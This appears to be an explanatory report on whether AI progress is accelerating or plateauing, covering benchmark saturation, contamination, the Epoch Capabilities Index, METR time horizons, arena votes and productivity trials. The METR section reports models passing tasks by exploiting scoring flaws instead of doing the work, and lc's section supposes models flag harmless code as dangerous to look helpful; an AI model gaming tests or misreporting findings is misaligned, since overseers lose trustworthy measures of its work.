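Akhtar and colleagues, of the EvalEval research coalition, examined 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from 61 reports by major developers. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and known faults. In the study, a benchmark is saturated if the top models score close to the maximum and their scores no longer reliably separate them. If the top models are level but well below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may still outscore them.

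To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues took the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and compared the gap with the uncertainty in the scores:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of questions, and scores are fractions between 0 and 1. If the top five scores are equal, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, they spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study calls high.

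The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the study calculates standard error. The usual formula divides by *n*, but the study divides by √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate. This treats a 500-question test as if it had 22 questions. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be about 0.14, which counts as low, even though the gap between first and fifth would still be small enough to arise by chance. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but their order changed little, so the ranking is more reliable than the count.

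Older benchmarks were more often saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those less than two years old), although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, but the formula makes that likely, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but with only 8 private benchmarks in the sample, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

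The index also compares models at a single date, so it can't show whether they are improving. Five companies could all advance quickly and remain level with one another. This weakens another argument Marcus made in 2024, that five to seven recent models were about as good as GPT-4 and none was clearly better. The lack of a clearly better model did suggest slow progress at the top, but the number of models that matched GPT-4 mainly showed that other companies had caught up.

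### When scores rise faster than capability

Developers have strong reasons to raise scores on well-known tests, so rising scores can mislead as badly as flat ones. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI.

The simplest way a benchmark score can misrepresent capability is that the questions end up in the training data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) checked 20 benchmarks and reported that some base models, which have only been through pre-training, could reproduce entire test questions and their reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked questions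 substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the models' ranking.

Scores can also rise when no question has leaked. Developers try many versions of a model and keep those that do well on the test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting. Suppose a company trains 20 versions that would all average 70% over many such tests, and tests each on 500 questions. If their results vary independently by chance, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, so the company can announce a gain of about four points without having improved the model.

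A developer may also train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble the test. The higher score then reflects a real improvement at such tasks, but it isn't evidence of a general ability. *Task Contamination* (2023) made this point about tests meant to show how well a model handles a task it has hardly seen before. If training included many examples of the task, the score misrepresents how well the model handles new ones. For a customer who needs only that task, the gain may still be as useful as it looks.

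Secret questions help to detect the first problem, memorised answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern. Detecting whether OpenAI trained the model on similar mathematics requires a different kind of test, because such training would help with both groups of problems.

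### Checking whether a plateau is real

Whether a flat score means flat capability depends first on how much room remains above the top score, after excluding questions that nobody can answer correctly. At the start of 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 19 points below 100%, but perhaps only 3 of those points were attainable. Very low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model can improve a good deal before it solves its first few questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested AI systems on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. If its successor also solved two, that would be weak evidence of a plateau, and nobody knows how many of the 68 any system could solve on that budget.

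Newer tests can show whether models are still improving after scores on an old test have neared the maximum. But people who design new tests usually choose questions that current models get wrong, so the next models are almost bound to score higher. Such a gain shows that capability is not flat, but it is a poor guide to how fast capability is improving. If the best score on a new test stayed around 40% through several releases, that would be much stronger evidence of a plateau than a score that stayed around 90% on MMLU, provided the new test had sound questions and a suitable harness.

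The last check is whether unrelated tests agree, since a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the others, and training specifically for one should not help much on the rest. GPT-6 Astra improved on the ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard harness. It also scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on a combined index of other tests, though it only tied with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The two gains have no common unit, so judging the pace of progress requires putting the tests on one scale.

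In 2024, Marcus tried a check of this kind with Connections, a New York Times word puzzle on which he thought bright people could score 90% or more. Scores rose sharply from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, then only modestly to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. All the models scored far below 90%, so a ceiling could not explain the small gains, which makes this better evidence than his MMLU chart. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rose slowly in the year to August 2024, so Marcus was probably right that progress had been slow since GPT-4. But the slow period ended five months after his essay, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

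## How can one test whether the long-run trend has changed?

To tell whether progress has sped up or slowed over several years, researchers need a scale that covers both weak and strong models, and a way to distinguish a real change in the rate from chance variation. The two scales used most in this debate are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

### One scale from many benchmarks

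The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It predicts the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* with this formula:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ[*α*(*b*) × (*C*(*m*) − *D*(*b*))]

*C*(*m*) is the model's capability and *D*(*b*) is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. σ is the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope *α*(*b*) sets how steeply scores rise with capability. It is high if the questions are about equally hard and low if they range from easy to hard.

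Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to 1,324 published scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had taken every benchmark, but the method only needs enough overlap between them. Suppose that an older model has taken an easy test and a hard one, while a newer model has taken only the hard one (the figures are invented):

| | Easy test | Hard test |
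|---|---|---|
| Older model | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model | not tested | 73% |

For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0. The older model's 88% on the easy test then means its capability is 2, because σ(2) is 88%. Its 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. The newer model's 73% on the hard test puts it one unit above that difficulty, so its capability is 4. It should score 98% on the easy test, and researchers can compare it with every model that has taken the easy test, including those that never took the hard one.

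A link that depends on a single model is unreliable. If the hard test's slope were 2, the same scores would imply a capability of 3 for the newer model, and its lead would be half as large. Scores from two models are not enough to determine the slope, so Ho and colleagues used only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

The fit determines only relative values, so the scale needs two fixed points. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16). The formula contains no dates, so the method does not assume this steady rise.

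The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The index could therefore rise faster if developers concentrated on the skills its benchmarks cover. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. This makes the scale least certain at the top, where a recent slowdown would appear.

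### Task length as a scale

METR's scale uses a more familiar unit, the time people take to complete a task. The original study combined three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one set consisted of 66 short software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, while another contained research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people with suitable expertise on these tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that these times strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

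METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. It can be written as

chance of success = σ[*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)]

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. For example, a hypothetical model with an 8-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.46 would have a 39% chance at a 16-hour task and an 80% chance at a 1-hour task, so its 80% horizon would be 1 hour. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the model may finish the tasks much faster.

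A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, credits Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of 14 hours but an 80% horizon of only 1 hour (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and a poor guide to reliability. That is a good reason not to read the 50% horizon as the length of job one can hand over to a model. It matters less for the trend, because the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate. Witkin, a severe critic of the method, accepts this in *Against the METR graph*.

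Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all unusually slow, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, but horizons would still double at the same rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by varying the human times. An error as large as the usual spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

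ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. METR's chart would then understate the horizons of recent models, and true growth would be faster than it shows.

### Are equal steps equal progress?

Both scales may still stretch or compress progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the rate of AI progress need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. If he is right, a bend in a chart could come from the scale rather than the models.

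In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

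The best models crossed most of that easy range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o1, with about 40. This would tend to make growth in 2023 and 2024 look too fast compared with later growth, so it can't explain why horizons have grown faster since. METR's chart may even understate the speed-up.

Even if Lewis is right, an analyst can still check whether a particular measure is rising faster than before, and whether measures built in different ways change slope at the same time. But agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include many programming tasks.

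### The doubling time depends on the window

In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depended heavily on the first year included:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

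The growth rates follow from the doubling times. For example, a horizon that doubles every 89 days doubles 4.1 times a year, so it grows about 17-fold (2^4.1). Someone can make progress look astonishing, rather than merely fast, by quoting the last row instead of the first. *METR Time Horizons* discusses the same update and bases its estimate of tenfold growth a year on a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models.

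A long window averages over periods that may have had different rates. A short one is closer to the current rate, but it contains fewer models, so one strong release near the end can change the slope. The three windows also overlap. The period since 2019 includes the fast years since 2024, so comparing those two rows understates how much the rate changed. An analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the one with the most striking slope will often find a change where there is none.

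The estimated doubling time also depends on the set of tasks. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, all much slower than METR's later figure of 89 days for the period since 2024. Newer models explain part of the difference, but METR had also changed the tasks by then. GPT-5's horizon was 27 times GPT-4's on the old tasks, by Obsolete's figures, and about 45 times on the new ones, by Lee's rounded figures. The same two models thus imply a doubling time of about 183 days on the old tasks and 160 on the new.

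The update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR timed people on only 5 of the 31. The most recent part of the trend therefore depends more on estimated human times than the earlier part does. METR also warns that its tracker page may omit some releases because testing takes so much work, so a gap in the chart does not mean that no better model came out.

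### Where the time-horizon scale runs out

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. By early 2026 it was short of tasks that models usually fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated.

METR then tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. If a model completed three of those five, its success rate would be 60%, but the 95% range would run from 23% to 88%, which barely shows whether the model is above or below the 50% line. METR therefore treats values above 16 hours as unreliable, and a plateau or sudden jump in that range would be weak evidence about the models' progress.

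Cheating makes the problem worse. Some models pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The fitted horizon is lower if METR counts these attempts as failures than if it counts them as successes. In June 2026, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if they counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider either figure robust.

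Because long tasks are scarce, people have tried to predict time horizons from other scores. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their equation implies that the 50% horizon doubles with about every 4.5 ECI points, and Naam cites a rule of thumb of about five points for the 80% horizon. With the ECI rising by 15 points a year, the rule of thumb implies that the 80% horizon doubles every four months. Naam also reports Todd's later estimate, based on Anthropic's internal version of the index, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

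Such a prediction cannot confirm that time horizons are still on trend, because it depends on the link between index and horizon in weaker models also holding for stronger ones. If horizons had begun to lag behind the index, the prediction would not show it.

METR published a new set of measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that it includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models. But growth in time horizons would still be exponential if the doubling time had lengthened from four months to eight.

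For tasks that require judgement, the new results show improvement but are too coarse to give a rate, like a doubling time. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

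Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers the most careful published test of whether the trend has changed. Epoch used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test. It then fitted eight curves to each, where *y* is the measure and *t* is time in years:

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
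|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | A constant rate |
| Two lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a new rate or both |
| Line with an optional break | A statistical criterion decides whether the slope changes once, and when | One new rate at most |
| Line with a logarithmic term | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | A rate that rises steadily |
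| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | A rate that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Growth without limit by a fixed date |

On a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against time, a straight line means the doubling time is constant, and a line that curves upward means it is shrinking.

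A flexible curve can always match past data at least as closely as a straight line, even if the extra bend only follows chance variation. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later results. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and repeating the comparison, until it had used all the data. Epoch had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months following the data used in each fit.

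Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the record scores into daily values, one by holding each score until the next record and one by drawing a line between records. The last method prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. To see which curves were nearly as good as the best, Epoch left out single observations or short stretches of data and checked whether the ranking changed.

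Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had accelerated, compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. The reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate or which curve progress was following.

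Epoch chose its candidate curves in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had arrived in 2024. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to draw a second line, so the success of the two-line curve is not quite a success in forecasting. The main finding still holds, because smooth curves that made no assumption about reasoning models also beat the single straight line. The cause is less certain, because within the same few months developers also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

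Epoch found no sign of acceleration on WeirdML V2, where the single straight line predicted best. The test allows a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the data covered only about a year of models from before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch might have missed an acceleration.

The exception matters because the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately targeted these fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated as much where answers are harder to check. The three measures also overlap, with FrontierMath, for example, contributing to both the ECI and the mathematics index, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. The evidence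 for acceleration is good in mathematics and programming but thin elsewhere.

Epoch's test was also much better suited to finding a speed-up than a slowdown. Epoch did not allow the last five curves in the table to bend downwards. The two curves made of straight lines could show the rate falling, but not rising in 2024 and then falling in 2025 or 2026. Testing whether progress has slowed since GPT-5 would require adding a curve with a second break.

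### How long does a change take to show?

If the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year and the rate halves to 7.5, the best model will be only 3.75 points below the old trend after six months. Whether this is detectable depends on how far scores scatter around the trend. We can assume a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about the uncertainty in a single score, since Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of 2.0.

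One model that is 3.75 points low is then nearly two standard deviations below the old trend, which is suggestive but could still be chance. More models help. If a new one arrives every six weeks, the standard error of the new yearly rate is

2 / √[sum of (*t* − average *t*)²]

where *t* is each model's release date in years. The table shows the expected results for an analyst who uses only the models released since the change:

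| Months since the change | Models since then | Gap from the old trend | 95% range for the new yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3.8 points | −7 to 22 |
| 9 | 6 | 5.6 points | 0 to 15 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.5 points | 3 to 12 |
| 18 | 12 | 11.3 points | 5 to 10 |

After six months, the data are compatible with a complete stop and also with faster progress than before. The old rate of 15 is at the edge of the range after nine months and clearly outside it after a year. An analyst who knew exactly when the change began and where the old trend stood could narrow the six-month range to between 2 and 13. But people usually suspect a slowdown because recent scores look disappointing, and then choose the starting date to fit those scores.

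A doubling of the rate is easier to detect because it opens a gap of 15 points a year instead of 7.5. This fits Epoch's simulations, in which a doubling became detectable within two to three months. A slowdown may also produce fewer record-breaking models, which leaves less data for detecting it. The calculation assumes that errors in different scores are independent, but two models from one company may share strengths and weaknesses.

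The same arithmetic applies to the ECI since GPT-5. On Epoch's September 2026 figures, the frontier gained 7.5 points less in the year after GPT-5's release than in the year before. The comparison uses three scores, and the middle one counts twice because it ends one year and starts the next. With an error of 2 points in each score, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or 4.9. The apparent slowdown is about 1.5 times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it.

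### Claude Mythos Preview as a single point

In the spring of 2026, many people suspected that AI progress had sped up. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview followed about two months later with a striking ability to find and exploit security flaws. Todd calculated that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. But outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch's own scale, which was in line with the existing trend.

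Todd at first thought the two indices disagreed, probably because they contained different benchmarks. A reader pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that Naam had only converted the scores to Epoch's scale. Anthropic's chart compared Mythos with earlier Anthropic models, while Naam's included OpenAI and Google models. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI, so a large jump could bring the company level with the frontier without pushing the frontier above its trend.

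Todd considered four explanations for the jump. First, it might be a fluke or the result of Anthropic catching up. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it could not repeat; Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Third, models might be acquiring general skills that make ever longer tasks easier. Fourth, AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd found the first two most plausible. He doubted the fourth because he thought AI was making researchers only about 1.6 times as productive, which he expected to make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

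Three explanations for a sudden jump in scores fit equally well on the day the new model appears, but they predict different scores for later models. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year, and a new model gains 7.5 points in two months when the trend implies 2.5. Six months later, the trend implies a total gain of 10 points. If the model was a fluke, its successor's total gain should be near 10. If the developer made a one-off leap and then returned to its old pace, the total should be near 15. If progress has become three times as fast, it should be near 30.

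A single model also changes a fitted trend very little. If twelve earlier models, spaced six weeks apart, lie on the trend line and the thirteenth is 5 points above it, the estimated rate rises only from 15 to about 16.3 points a year. That is far less than the tripling someone might infer from the thirteenth model alone.

Todd therefore listed what to watch next, including whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend, and whether METR would put Mythos's 80% time horizon at about 6 hours, as its other scores suggested. Naam gives the figure as 4 hours. That is well above the 1 hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6, but below what he expected if Mythos was six months of progress in two months.

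The later public scores do not show a lasting acceleration on the ECI either. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, the frontier rose at almost exactly the same yearly rate as in the period before. Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change in pace, but he argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the Anthropic data with those models included and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the data well.

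## What do users' judgements and results at work show?

Most of the tests behind benchmark scores, the ECI and time horizons can be marked by a computer or against an official solution. Users can also judge AI by saying which of two answers they prefer, reporting whether a new model helps them more than the last, or trying to get work done with it.

### Blind votes

The best-known collection of users' preferences is LMArena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

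The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the ratings of models A and B, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

The site chooses the ratings that make this formula best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^−0.25, or 0.56, so A should win 1 / 1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A lead of 200 points implies 76%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A chain of votes can link models that were never compared directly, so the ratings can cover several years.

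Hiding the models' names prevents a company's reputation from influencing the vote. Ratings also have no maximum, unlike benchmark scores, which stop at 100%. But ratings can flatten while models improve, because many people ask easy questions. If an old model and a new one answer 80% of prompts equally well, and the new model wins 80% of the votes on the rest, it would win 56% of all votes and lead by about 42 points. On the hard prompts alone, it would lead by about 240.

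LMArena's researchers saw this effect when they introduced a separate ranking for hard prompts in May 2024. Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, was level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind it on the hard ones. As models improve, more of users' prompts become easy for all of them, so a later advance may move the overall rating less than an equally large earlier one.

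Voters also respond to presentation. In August 2024 the same researchers added terms for differences in length and formatting to the formula, to estimate how two models would compare if their answers looked alike. Length had by far the largest effect, with longer answers winning more often. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Voters who don't know the answer to their own question may also prefer a confident mistake to a correct reply, and adjusting for style will not detect this.

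*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions privately on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. Two identical copies of a model received scores 17 points apart, so a company could gain from picking the highest score even if its versions were equally good.

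The study also found that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Such data helps a company train a model for the kinds of prompts that visitors write. When Singh and colleagues added this data to a model's training, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score did not improve. LMArena disputed some of the study's figures and said its rules were the same for every developer.

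Llama 4 shows how poorly an arena score can reflect the model people get. In April 2025, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place on LMArena, but the version Meta released ranked about 32nd when the site added it. Anyone judging Meta's progress by those two results would have seen a large gain followed by a large drop. For comparisons over time, the most useful scores count only votes on released models and hard prompts, and adjust for style.

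### When new models feel no better

In March 2025 lc, a LessWrong user whose company used language models to search software for security flaws, published *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had brought the company a clear improvement in June 2024, but no later model had made a significant difference to the results on its own tests or its ability to find new bugs. Founders of other AI start-ups had told lc much the same. Gary Marcus similarly said that businesses in general had not found the models of 2025 much more useful than earlier ones.

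Lc's company had its own tests and a financial interest in finding a better model, so nostalgia or inattention is unlikely to explain this impression. Slow progress on benchmarks can't explain it either, since the ECI rose quickly between June 2024 and March 2025. Lc offered three possible explanations: companies might be cheating on benchmarks, benchmarks might not measure usefulness, or models might be capable but tend to report harmless code as dangerous in order to look helpful. The second explanation fits Epoch AI's test for acceleration, which found faster progress mainly in mathematics and programming. A model could become much better at competition mathematics without becoming better at deciding which flaws in a large program matter.

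Progress has since become especially easy to see in the field where lc saw none, as was clear from Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. This doesn't make lc's report wrong about early 2025, but a year without noticeable gains at one task is a poor basis for predicting the next year.

People who use the newest models for AI research now value them highly. In an OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) reports a second survey, of 101 staff members. Asked how much of their team they would give up to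 keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent said 40%. (An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as editing files and running programs.)

These answers come from people who work for the company that makes the agents, and nobody had to dismiss a colleague. But the first question compares the new model directly with an old one, which few surveys do. The staff's behaviour is also consistent with their answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (18 November). Both figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, which the researchers don't pay, so heavy use may partly reflect that agents are free to them.

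### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A programmer can judge AI's work more concretely by deciding whether to accept it. METR ran such a test in 2026, reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it makes it part of the program. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a change as correct if it passes hidden tests. METR asked four people who maintain the software behind some of its coding problems to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would merge them.

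Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only about two thirds of those. After using that rate to correct the models' results, METR still found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the corrected merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards, for example because of a useless comment.

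The data are too thin to prove that models had stopped getting better at writing usable code, though some programmers read the results that way. The study covered only a handful of models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and just one came from OpenAI, so a trend line through all of them mixes differences between companies with change over time. The Claude models did improve. METR estimated that merge rates had risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but it called this difference only suggestive.

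The models were also judged more strictly than human programmers usually are, because they had only one attempt. A human programmer whose change is rejected can read the reviewers' feedback and try again. A change rejected for a useless code comment might be accepted after one sentence of feedback. The study is therefore good evidence that test results overstate how much finished code a model produces alone, but weaker evidence about how much a model helps a programmer who works with it.

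### Are developers faster?

METR tested the second question directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 16 programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When they used AI, most worked with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

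That mistake shows that any report of how a model feels in use may be wrong. But the mistake was in AI's favour, so it gives no reason to discount complaints like lc's.

The programmers' slowdown is more likely to have come from the time they spent writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting the code than from the way organisations work. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, gives the second explanation, but the trial measured individual programmers on single tasks in projects they already knew, so company procedures can't have had much effect.

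METR began a new trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). For ten programmers from the first trial, AI now reduced the time they needed by an estimated 18%. The 95% range ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so AI may still have made them slower. For 47 new participants, the estimated reduction was 4%, and the range also included no effect.

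These figures probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to do them without AI, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but it could not tell from the trial by how much. It then changed the trial's design.

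If the two estimates for returning programmers were exact, AI would have gone from making tasks take 19% longer to making them take 18% less time, and the time a task took with AI, relative to without it, would have fallen by about 31%. Better models may not explain all of the improvement, since the programmers had also had months to learn how to use AI. But the trials don't support the idea that AI tools stopped becoming more useful to programmers after early 2025.

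Effects on whole businesses will be much harder to see. The National cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis that put generative AI's share of working hours at 5.7% in August 2025. Even if a new model doubled the extra output from AI in those hours, from 50% to 100%, total output would rise by less than 3%, and ordinary changes in sales or staffing could easily hide that. Flat productivity at a company that uses little AI is therefore very weak evidence about whether models are improving.

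### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies use AI far more heavily, and two of them have published how often it succeeds. For its September report, OpenAI used an agent to classify its researchers' requests by how long a person would need to do them and whether AI had completed them. From January to July, success rates generally rose for several of the task lengths. But in the latest six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

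The November report covers a longer period and gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

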